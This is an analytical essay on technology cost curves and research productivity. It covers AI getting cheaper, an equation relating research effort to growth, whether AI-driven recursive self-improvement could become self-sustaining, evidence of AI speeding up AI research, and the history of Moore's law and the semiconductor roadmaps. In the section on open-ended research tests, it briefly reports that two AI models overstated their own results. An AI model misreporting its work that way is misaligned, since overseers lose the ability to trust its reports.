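Other technologies improve for a time and then stall. Airliners cruise no faster than they did around 1960. The energy scholar Vaclav Smil has used this example to argue that Moore's law gives people unrealistic hopes for technologies outside electronics. Space exploration is a less clear case. Berleant, Kodali and colleagues (2021), in *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space*, measured how long probes to the Moon, planets and other bodies kept working. Over the whole record,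 lifespans doubled every seven years, but nearly all the gain came before the 1990s.

Growth in spacecraft lifespans may have slowed because newcomers to space tend to start with short-lived craft, which lowers the average, or because the technology itself stalled. In NASA's missions alone, lifespans have doubled every 17 years since the early 1990s, which suggests that newcomers explain only part of the slowdown. The early gains may also look larger than they were, because Berleant and colleagues plotted each lifespan against the year the craft stopped working. The first of these probes flew in 1959, so none that failed in 1965 could have lasted more than six years. Moore's and Wright's laws fitted the record almost equally well, but neither curve shows the slowdown.

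### How fast AI is getting cheaper

Most of these rates are much lower than recent estimates for AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes research by Epoch AI on the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Epoch AI took the cheapest model that could reach the score at each date, and found that the cost fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do as well for 0.04 cents a question.

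The table compares this with the other technologies in the study, using the yearly rates in Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*.

| Technology | Period | Yearly fall in cost | Time to become ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity (US) | 1892–1973 | 1.05-fold | 47 years |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991–2024 | 1.16-fold | 16 years |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 1.51-fold | 5.6 years |
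| DNA sequencing | 2001–2025 | 1.84-fold | 3.8 years |
| AI at a given test score | Since 2023 | 13-fold | 11 months |

The comparison uses three years of data for AI but decades for the other technologies, and the longer records average fast periods with slow ones. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing faster than the rate of Moore's* notes that the computing data stop in 2001 and the electricity data in 1973. The AI measure may also capture the steepest part of the fall in cost. When a model first reaches a new score, the cost of matching it drops by 66% a quarter, but two years later it drops by only 32% a quarter. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company with a new capability can charge extra until competitors catch up. Even the slower rate is a 4.7-fold drop a year, much faster than the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing.

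Epoch AI measures 49% yearly growth in chip performance per dollar. On a logarithmic scale, that explains only about a sixth of the fall. The rest must come from other sources, such as better models, more efficient software and lower profit margins.

Some of the fall may also be due to AI companies selling at a loss with their investors' money, and Nils Lehr asks how much in a comment on the article. If they are, confidence in the future of AI would make the measured trend steeper without any improvement in the technology. But subsidies alone cannot produce a fall this large. A 13-fold fall each year compounds to about 2,200-fold in three years. If companies went from charging the full cost to charging half of it over those three years, the underlying fall would still be about 10-fold a year.

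Other methods give much lower figures. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and used scores from many benchmarks to adjust them for quality. The adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Without the adjustment, the price of the same model fell by only about 10% a year. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models that reason at length use more tokens, the units of text that customers pay for.

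The disagreement is partly about whose costs to count. Epoch AI's figure applies to a customer who always switches to the cheapest model that meets a fixed level of performance. Zhu's index tracks model prices across the market, where many customers use the savings to buy longer and better answers. The claim that AI gets 13 times cheaper a year is therefore reasonable for a fixed test score, but it does not mean customers' bills are shrinking.

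The choice of tests also affects the estimate. When Zhu removed benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the estimated yearly fall in price changed by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the original estimate. *The Price of Progress* cites a study in which the cost of correct answers fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.2-fold on another. The fall is fast on all these tests, but nobody can yet measure its rate very precisely.

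### Research effort and the growth rate

Cost curves do not show how much work went into them. A technology could improve by 10% a year because the same hundred researchers keep finding better methods, or because the hundred became a thousand. Economists separate these cases with an equation for the level of a technology, *A*, and the research effort devoted to it, *S*:

d*A*/d*t* = θ*S*^λ *A*^(1 − β)

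The constant θ measures how fruitful the field is. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort adds. It is 1 if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and less than 1 if they partly repeat each other's work. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *g*:

*g* = θ*S*^λ *A*^(−β)

If β is zero, a research team of constant size produces exponential growth indefinitely. If β is above zero, every advance makes the next percentage gain harder, so growth slows unless effort rises. To keep *g* constant, *S*^λ must grow as fast as *A*^β, so effort has to grow exponentially at a rate of β*g*/λ.

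Two opposing effects determine β. Better technology gives researchers better tools, which pushes β down, but researchers also solve the easier problems first, which pushes it up. The argument for accelerating returns requires better tools to at least make up for the problems getting harder. If they more than make up for it, β is negative, and even constant research effort produces hyperbolic growth.

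Kurzweil's model of tools that build better tools amounts to setting β to zero, so it makes no allowance for harder problems.

### Chips, crops and medicine

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured research productivity, the growth rate divided by research effort. They needed cases with good data on both growth and effort. They generally measured effort by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

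Chip density doubled at a roughly constant rate, about every two years. But by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen by about 7% a year.

We can use these figures to estimate β. Density doubled every two years, a growth rate of about 0.35 a year, and research effort grew by about 0.07 a year. If extra researchers do not duplicate each other's work, β is 0.07 divided by 0.35, or 0.2. In that case, each doubling of density cut research productivity by about 13%.

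If β were zero, as in Kurzweil's model, an 18-fold rise in effort would have made chips improve 18 times as fast, with density doubling every six weeks. If β is 0.2 and the number of researchers had stayed at its early level, chips would have improved more and more slowly. Density would have risen 14-fold in the first ten years instead of 32-fold, and 77-fold in 20 years instead of about 1,000-fold.

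Chips are a favourable case. Van Reenen (2017), one of Bloom's co-authors, reports in a research brief on the same work that research productivity fell by about 5% a year for corn, soybean, cotton and wheat yields, and at a similar rate for research that reduced deaths from cancer and heart disease. The 7% fall for chips was faster, but chips also improve much faster than crops. If crop yields rise by 2% a year, for example, β is about 2.5, and doubling yields cuts research productivity by more than 80%.

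Research effort across the economy as a whole has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). A later study by Boeing and Hünermund used the same approach outside the United States and also found declining research productivity.

### Objections to falling research productivity

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether researchers should be judged against constant exponential growth. A team that adds the same number of bushels per acre every year achieves a smaller percentage gain each time, so by that standard its research productivity falls by definition. Chip density rises about a millionfold in 40 years of doubling every two years. Counting the components added per chip instead of the percentage gain reverses the result for chips, making each researcher more than 50,000 times as productive.

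Both measures are correct. The absolute gain is the better guide to whether research is still worthwhile, but the percentage gain is the relevant measure for the claim that technology grows exponentially. Maintaining the same percentage growth in chips, crops or medicine has required more researchers.

Another objection is that the fall in research productivity may come from crowding. If 18 teams race to solve one problem, 17 may duplicate the winner's work, and productivity falls even though the problem is no harder. Crowding makes λ less than 1 in the equation. With a λ of 0.75, the estimate of β for chips drops from 0.2 to 0.15, but the effort needed for steady growth stays the same because it depends on β divided by λ. Crowding is the more hopeful explanation, since better coordination could reduce it.

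The studies may also cover the wrong fields. Chips, crops and heart disease are old fields, and researchers may find easier problems in new ones. Kurzweil could argue that his theory predicts falling research productivity in any technology nearing the end of its S-curve. Bloom and colleagues found the same decline across firms and in the economy as a whole, where new fields should have made up for old ones. But the economy-wide figures depend on measures of growth that may miss new or better products, so they are weaker evidence than the data on chips.

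### Why a trend depends on spending

In the chip data, research effort doubles about every ten years. The world economy takes about 23 years to double, so the research required to keep chip density on its trend takes up a growing share of the world's resources. Chip makers coordinated much of that work through a shared roadmap. AI spending has risen far faster, and training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI.

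Forecasts from past trends depend on the unstated assumption that research effort will continue much as it has. Farmer and Lafond's method uses only past costs, but those costs fell while companies and governments were funding research, and in the fields that Bloom and colleagues studied, that spending was rising. The method's error ranges reflect ordinary changes in funding and some breaks in trend, but they don't indicate how a technology would fare if its funding stopped growing for the first time.

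As in Kurzweil's model, the equation gives the same result whether the money comes from sales or from investors hoping for future returns. A trend can continue only while customers, investors or governments are willing to pay for the research behind it.

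## AI that speeds up AI research

Chip makers kept chips improving at a steady rate by adding more and more people to the work. AI developers may have another source of effort, because AI systems can do some of the research that improves AI. If each improvement lets AI systems do enough additional research, progress could speed up even with the same number of human researchers and chips.

### Good's intelligence explosion as a feedback loop

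I. J. Good imagined a machine smarter than humans. It would design a successor that was even better at designing machines, and the process would repeat. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

That conclusion also assumes that the machines' design ability keeps up with the difficulty of the next improvement. Each machine is a better designer than the last, but its problem is also harder, because its predecessors have already found the easier improvements. If a machine is ten times as good at design and the next improvement is a hundred times as hard, the work takes ten times as long. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to Good in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They add that the loop can also stall for lack of computing power, data or other things that cleverer machines don't supply.

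People often call this loop recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what the term covers. According to Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), some writers apply it to any feedback from AI's abilities to AI development. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, or for AI development that needs no people. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up while researchers, computing power and other outside inputs stay constant.

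### When the loop accelerates

The research-effort equation from the previous section can express this condition:

d*A*/d*t* = θ*S*^λ *A*^(1 − β)

For AI, *A* can stand for the efficiency of the algorithms. When *A* doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and twice the efficiency lets those chips do twice as much research. Effort *S* is then proportional to *A*. If we write *S* = *cA*, where *c* is a constant, the equation becomes

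d*A*/d*t* = θ*c*^λ *A*^(1 + λ − β)

Dividing by *A* shows that the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ − β). If λ is greater than β, every improvement raises the growth rate, and growth is hyperbolic. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, efficiency keeps improving, but its growth rate falls.

The table shows three cases with λ = 1. In each, efficiency starts out growing at a rate that would double it in a year.

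| β | λ/β | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 11 months | 3 months | 5.4 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 13 months | 45 months | 21.6 years |

In the first case, the formula reaches infinity after 7.2 years. But the first doubling takes almost the same time in all three cases, so an observer could not tell which one applied from one or two years of data.

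The ratio λ/β varies widely between technologies. It is about 5 for chips, based on the figures in the previous section, so chips would have improved faster and faster if they could have done all the research themselves. In the crop example it is about 0.4, so progress would have slowed down even if better crops could have done the research.

### Estimates of the ratio for AI software

When efficiency grows at a steady rate, λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have been tripling every year, with effort measured as a combination of researchers and the computing power used for experiments. This makes the ratio 1, the border between acceleration and slowdown.

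Neither growth rate is well known, and the ratio is sensitive to both. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of how much algorithms improve in a year. If research effort triples each year, the ratio is 0.83 with an estimate of 2.5-fold for training the largest models, 1.14 with an estimate of 3.5-fold for the whole development process, and 2.1 with a 2026 estimate of tenfold.

The assumption that research effort rises in proportion to efficiency also needs testing. Cunningham and colleagues split it into two links, from efficiency to capability and from capability to research effort. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. In Epoch AI's data, doubling the computing power used for training adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling efficiency does the same. With a ratio of 1, acceleration then sustains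 itself only if 4.5 extra points double the research effort, which they put at about 15% more effort per point.

To see how close Anthropic might be to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8 with a Claude model from February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. The newer model scores 16 points higher. The threshold requires productivity to double every 4.5 points, so staff would have had to become nearly 12 times as productive to reach it. In an Anthropic survey, staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even that estimate is probably too high.

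This calculation suggests that acceleration was not yet self-sustaining, but the margin depends on the uncertain ratio. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, staff would need to become only 3.2 times as productive for acceleration to sustain itself, so a fourfold gain would be enough. The 9% is also an average, and recent improvements probably add more to research than earlier ones did, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

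### Why experiments may limit the loop

Researchers test most AI ideas by training models, which requires chips. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 10% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. A company with a million AI researchers and no extra chips would have far more ideas than it could test.

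How much this matters depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. Suppose research effort is proportional to the square root of the number of researchers times the square root of the computing power for experiments. If computing power is fixed, a hundred times as many researchers produce only ten times the effort. *S* then grows as the square root of *A*, so λ/β has to exceed 2 instead of 1. If instead every idea needs a fixed amount of computing power, extra researchers add nothing once all the chips are in use.

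In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu used changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power to try to measure how far each can replace the other, but the results were inconclusive. Better algorithms ease a shortage of computing power by reducing how much each experiment needs. They help less if an idea has to work in a very large model before anyone can trust it.

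Some improvements also help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power used for training. If *T* stays at 100 units, capability rises with *A* until *A* reaches 100. It then stays at 10,000, however good the algorithms become.

As with economic growth, a loop can start fast and then stall because AI helps with only part of the work. If training has two equally expensive steps and AI makes one free, the total cost halves, but further progress on that step can't lower it any more. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts.

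### Spending, hardware and algorithms

AI would probably be improving quickly even without this loop, because companies are spending much more on training. Epoch AI puts yearly growth at 3.5-fold for training costs and 49% for chip performance per dollar. At those rates, computing power would grow 5.2-fold a year, close to the four- to fivefold growth that Epoch AI measured directly for 2010 to 2024.

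The table adds better algorithms, with a low and a high estimate, and compares the contributions on a logarithmic scale.

| Source of progress | Growth per year | Share if algorithms improve 3-fold | Share if algorithms improve 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| More spending on training | 3.5-fold | 46% | 32% |
| Cheaper computing power | 1.49-fold | 14% | 10% |
| Better algorithms | 3-fold or 10-fold | 40% | 58% |

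Growing spending therefore accounts for between a third and nearly half of the progress. This understates the role of money, because companies also pay for the research behind better algorithms. Total staff at the leading AI companies grew by a factor of two to three each year between 2023 and 2025.

Better AI can bring in some of this money, which creates a second loop. A more capable model earns more revenue, which the company uses to buy more chips and train a better model. But Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue.

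In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker examined what would happen if growth in computing power slowed. They assumed that progress in algorithms depends on growing computing power, and concluded that time horizons grow in proportion to it. Under OpenAI's projections of its computing power, models would reach a one-month time horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies. Because the assumption rules out a self-sustaining loop in software, the result doesn't show whether automated researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

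The table shows roughly how much that assumption matters. Time horizons now double every 3.6 months. Suppose they follow the combined growth of computing power and algorithms, and spending on training stops growing. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year on their own, the doubling time lengthens to about 6.6 months. If their progress slows along with growth in computing power, it lengthens to about 15 months.

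### Longer tasks

Time horizons are the best-known measure of AI progress on research-related work. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to their success rates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the resulting time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model works alone.

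METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports a recent doubling time of 3.6 months, about half the earlier one. METR needed harder tasks because its previous set could not give reliable results above 16 hours.

Measurements of a single model are very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes a model whose estimated horizon ranged from 5 to 66 hours. At the current pace, going from the bottom of that range to the top would take more than a year. A trend across many models is more reliable, provided the errors don't all point the same way.

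METR's time horizons could be too long if its tasks suit AI better than real work does. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. METR acknowledges that its tasks are unusually clear and self-contained, and that the people it times lack the background knowledge of an experienced employee. These people probably take longer than an employee would, which makes the horizons look longer. A constant bias of this kind would not change the doubling time.

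The bias may change, because companies have reasons to train models to do well on METR's tests. The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes AI companies competing for the longest time horizon while investors study the chart for signs that the boom is fading.

### Code and research inside AI companies

Companies' own records reflect real research more closely, although several measure activity rather than progress. Claude had written 80% of Anthropic's code by mid-2026, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, which discusses Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Each person was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. By the third quarter, the figure was more than 45 times, according to Anthropic's October securities filing.

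Research has not sped up 45-fold, because engineers do more than write code and some of the extra code is worth little. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, argues that eight times as much code implies that researchers are more than twice as productive, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree. The gain in overall progress is smaller still, because research also needs experiments and some progress comes from larger training runs. Early in 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that engineers working 1.6 times as fast sped up AI progress by only 15% to 20%.

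People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers (2026), the median estimates were that AI raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, but METR doubts the size of the effect. Randomised trials would give better evidence. In one that METR ran in early 2025, experienced developers took about 20% longer when they used AI tools. When METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. They probably included those who expected the largest benefit, which would make the new data understate the gain.

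Anthropic tried to measure research directly in September 2026. It estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on its own models' ratings, so the same misjudgments could affect both the work and its grading. The share of work Claude led also doesn't show how much faster the work went.

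In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents finished, without help, 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

By this measure, AI had a time horizon of roughly three hours on real research work, far below the 27 hours that METR found on its own tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam sees such data as evidence that forecasts based on benchmarks are much too high. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied. But the success rates are hard to compare over time, because researchers may give agents harder or vaguer tasks of the same length as the agents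 improve, which would hide some of the progress.

### Tests of open-ended research

A research project also requires someone to choose an approach and recognise when it has failed. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. They could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models, which had already been exposed to the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

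In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 for AI use and separate funds for experiments. They did all the engineering without help, but the original authors graded the agents' papers as if for a leading conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

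The agents began with ideas much like the original authors', then tested them on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half the $3,000. When AI reviewers pointed out weaknesses, the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the study. A second AI system given one of the questions made nearly all the same mistakes.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had done the work and may have preferred their own approach. Other evidence on research judgment is more favourable to AI. When Anthropic compared choices that people and models made during AI research, its Mythos Preview model did better 64% of the time in April 2026. Both results can be right, because making one good choice is easier than running a six-day project. Even an AI that needs a person to rescue a failing project can save that person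 weeks of engineering.

### The public pace of discovery

If AI were speeding up research as a whole, discoveries should come faster. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for such a speedup in public records up to August. The clearest rise was in software security. Developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed six vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. AI found at least 18 of the 39. Mathematics had probably sped up too, but METR could not measure by how much.

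The records closest to AI research showed no clear acceleration. METR examined seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms, including the chess program Stockfish and a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. AI made five of the improvements in the training contest, but these accounted for a fairly small share of the total gain.

At least one of the seven has changed since. An exponent describes how the work of multiplying large matrices grows with their size. It had fallen by only 0.0024 since 2010, to about 2.371, when OpenAI published a method in October 2026 that lowers it to 2.25. In November the company released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better, as Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). The result is a major theoretical advance, but it does not necessarily make training cheaper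 at the matrix sizes AI companies use. Those companies may also be keeping more practical improvements secret, in which case much of the acceleration would not appear in public records.

### Whether the loop or more money explains the faster trend

METR gained access to some of that private evidence for an assessment of Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the assessment at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR studied internal test scores and spending data and conducted about 15 interviews. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause, and it attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research.

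This is the strongest evidence so far that the loop has begun to matter. But outsiders cannot check much of it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. It saw no sign that computing power, data or algorithms would hold back progress over the next year, but its view of these limits had changed several times during the investigation.

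A change of method can also speed up a trend. Epoch AI analyzed four measures of AI capability and found that three had accelerated. The best fit was two straight lines, one for older models and a steeper one for models that reason at length before answering. This kind of change can raise the growth rate once without starting a feedback loop. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, likewise warned that an unusually large increase in training computing power could explain one early sign of faster progress.

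AI research costs money even when AI does the work, because the AI runs on chips that somebody has to buy. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in late 2026, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. In the first half of that year, the share of the company's research computing power used to run AI for internal coding grew a hundredfold. So part of the extra research effort came from running far more AI, and only part from better models. Only the part from better models counts toward the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, and no company has held its spending constant to measure it.

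## Moore's law as a target for the chip industry

The chip industry is the best-documented case for the claim that believing in a trend helps to produce it. Its engineers published a forecast in 1965, turned it into a formal plan about 25 years later, and kept roughly to schedule until 2014. AI has a much shorter record, and nobody can yet separate the effect of better models from that of higher spending.

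### Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

In 1965 Gordon Moore was director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian company that had announced its first integrated circuit, a chip with four transistors, in 1961. Integrated circuits still cost more than hand-wired circuits, and NASA and the US military were almost the only customers. Moore argued in the trade magazine *Electronics* that integrated circuits would become the cheaper choice.

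The lithography specialist Chris Mack explains Moore's reasoning in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*. Putting more components on a chip lowers the cost of each one until defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. Each generation of manufacturing methods therefore has a number of components per chip at which each component costs least, and better methods raise that number. Moore plotted five points for the years 1959 to 1965, found that the number had doubled about every year, and extended the line another ten years, from about 64 components in 1965 to 65,000 in 1975.

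By 1975 Intel, which Moore had co-founded in 1968, was preparing a memory chip with some 32,000 components, within a factor of two of the forecast. That year Moore credited about half of the growth in component numbers to smaller components and larger chips, and the rest to what he called cleverness, meaning that designers left less unused space between components. But the new memory chip was a tight grid with no space left to save. Without cleverness the growth rate would halve, so Moore forecast a doubling every two years.

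Moore expected growth to finish slowing to its new rate by about 1980. The new type of memory failed because natural background radiation caused errors in it, and growth slowed almost at once. Moore predicted the new rate correctly but overestimated how many components chips would hold.

Moore later told the management researcher Ethan Mollick that he didn't think anyone was planning a business around the forecast in 1975. If he was right, the forecast was not self-fulfilling in its first ten years, when the number of components per chip was growing fastest. The engineer Carver Mead named it "Moore's law" around 1975, and Robert Noyce, who co-founded Intel with Moore, made it widely known in two magazine articles in 1977.

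### How well the data fitted

Noyce reprinted Moore's graph without explaining how Moore had chosen the points. Moore had included only chips close to the limit of what manufacturers could make, and had left a gap between 1965 and 1968 because he knew of no chip complex enough to include. Readers could easily mistake the graph for an unbroken record of the whole industry.

In 2006 Mollick checked Moore's law against 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. The number of transistors per square millimetre had doubled about every 26 months. An exponential curve explained 76% of the variation in this density, and 97% of the variation in processor speeds. Growth in those years was fairly close to exponential, although a good fit can't show what caused it.

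Popular accounts usually give a doubling time of 18 months, but none of the authors Mollick asked could trace that number to its source. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2020) links it to memory chips, which from the mid-1970s held four times as many bits with each new generation, about every three years. The chips were also getting bigger, so bits per chip rose faster than transistors per square millimetre. Over 20 years, doubling every 18 months gives a 10,000-fold increase, while doubling every 26 months gives a 600-fold one.

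### Why companies needed a shared date

Making a chip takes many steps that depend on one another. A lithography machine that uses light to print finer circuit patterns on silicon is of little use without a light-sensitive coating that can hold those patterns and instruments that can find smaller defects. Different companies make these products, and each may need years to develop its part.

In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody describes how chip makers also left more and more of their long-range research to equipment suppliers, universities, research consortia and governments. These organisations depended on one another but could not fully see one another's plans.

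Without a common date for the next generation of chips, a supplier that invests early may wait years for customers, and one that is late holds up everyone else. Suppose that generation needs ten suppliers, and each has an 80% chance of guessing the right year on its own. All ten will guess right only 11% of the time. A well-known trend gives them all the same transistor size to prepare for and the same date. The date doesn't have to be the best possible one, as long as each company expects the others to keep to it.

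A company that missed the date could lose a market, even if it was late because it had tried to move too fast. The first company to sell a new generation of memory chips could cut its costs through large-scale production, and latecomers had to match the falling prices because one company's chips could replace another's. Most American companies were late with the 64-kilobit generation around 1980 because they tried methods intended for the next one. Japanese companies improved their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983 they had three-quarters of world sales of this type of memory.

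Before Japanese companies entered the market, a delay at a few American companies could postpone a whole generation of chips. Mollick concludes that foreign competition did much to keep the industry on pace. Competition can push companies even if they don't believe in Moore's law, but a known trend helps them judge how fast their rivals will move. *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"* (Schaller, 1996) quotes an interview in which Moore said that everyone in the industry knew they would fall behind if they left the curve, "so it sort of drives itself".

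Customers may have added to the pressure. Software companies came to expect more powerful machines and wrote larger programs for them. Microsoft's Basic grew from 4,000 lines of code in 1975 to about half a million twenty years later. Larger programs gave people a reason to buy faster chips, and those sales paid for the next generation. Schaller thought the software industry offered some evidence for this feedback loop, but that nobody had yet confirmed or disproved it.

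### The semiconductor roadmaps

American chip makers began writing down target dates when they were losing ground to Japan. According to *International Technology Roadmaps*, an insiders' history by Spencer and Seidel, the first plan came from workshops in 1987 and 1988 that helped set up Sematech, a research consortium of US chip makers. In 1991 a group from industry and government produced a more ambitious plan, MicroTech 2000, which aimed to bring chip technology forward by about one generation by 2000. Many in the industry thought this was possible but questioned whether it was worth the money.

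The Semiconductor Industry Association then took over, with Moore as head of its technology committee. In November 1992 about 200 specialists met in Texas to agree on a 15-year plan. The plan set dated targets for the size of the smallest features on a chip, the number of bits in a memory chip, the diameter of silicon wafers and much else. It also divided up the cost of processing a wafer, with 35% for lithography, so suppliers knew how much their equipment could cost and when it had to be ready.

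The planners had largely extended the existing trend. They wanted memory chips to go from 16 megabits on 132 square millimetres in 1992 to 16 gigabits on 1,000 square millimetres in 2007. At that rate, bits per square millimetre would double about every 25 months, almost the same as the 26 months Mollick found for earlier chips.

For the 1994 edition of the roadmap, the planners assumed that complexity would keep quadrupling every three years. Many experts doubted this, but they could not agree on how much slower growth would be, so the assumption stayed. It then influenced spending, because Sematech organised its programmes around the roadmap and the US government used it to help decide which chip research to fund. As the supply chain became more global, the American roadmap grew into the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors.

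### The speed-up of the 1990s

Chip makers soon moved faster than their own plan. According to Flamm, a new generation of manufacturing technology arrived about every three years until the mid-1990s, then about every two years until 2014. The table compares the planned dates with Intel's approximate dates.

| Smallest feature (nanometres) | MicroTech 2000 plan of 1991 | Roadmaps of 1992 and 1994 | Intel processors |
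|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 1993 | 1995 | 1995 |
| 250 | 1996 | 1998 | 1997 |
| 180 | 1998 | 2001 | 1999 |
| 120–130 | 2000 | 2004 | 2002 |

Each generation made the smallest features about 30% narrower, so a transistor took up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). If the cost of processing a given area of silicon stays the same, halving the area every three years makes transistors 21% cheaper a year, and halving it every two years makes them 29% cheaper a year.

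Flamm gives much of the credit to coordination. Sematech sponsored the roadmaps to bring in new technology sooner and help American companies compete, and Flamm concludes that this apparently worked for more than a decade. But the 1992 and 1994 roadmaps set dates for new technology three years apart, so companies could not have reached a two-year cycle by following them.

The roadmap might still have caused the speed-up by giving companies a date to beat. If a company knows that its rivals are preparing for 1998, it can aim for 1997 and charge high prices for a year. Once several companies do this, the planners have to start the next roadmap from an earlier date. The actual dates in the table fit this account, but they would also fit any other cause of faster progress.

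Intel had its own reason to move quickly, because it needed to catch up with the memory makers. Flamm notes that it stopped making memory chips in 1985 and fell behind in manufacturing. In 1991 it was three years behind. It adopted new generations of manufacturing technology every two years while the rest of the industry took three, and it caught up in 1997. Until then, Intel was adopting generations that memory makers already had in production, so it could move quickly without any shared belief in a trend. But catching up can't explain why Intel kept roughly the same pace for another 17 years. Coordination and competition are likelier reasons.

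Demand was also unusually strong. Spencer and Seidel report that the industry grew by more than 25% a year in 1993 and 1994, compared with a long-run average of over 15%. Companies with fast-growing sales could afford to replace their equipment sooner. Economists cannot easily separate these causes, because there was no chip industry without a roadmap to use as a comparison. Estimates of when the change happened also differ. The industry's roadmaps first dated it to 1995 and later to 1998, while the economists Ana Aizcorbe, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argued for the mid-1990s. Flamm finds their case persuasive.

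We can still estimate the most that the speed-up could have added. Between 1995 and 2014 there was time for 9.5 generations on a two-year cycle, or 6.3 on a three-year cycle. If every generation halved the area of a transistor, the two-year cycle made transistors about 720 times as dense by 2014, compared with 80 times on a three-year cycle. The faster cycle therefore increased density by at most a further factor of nine.

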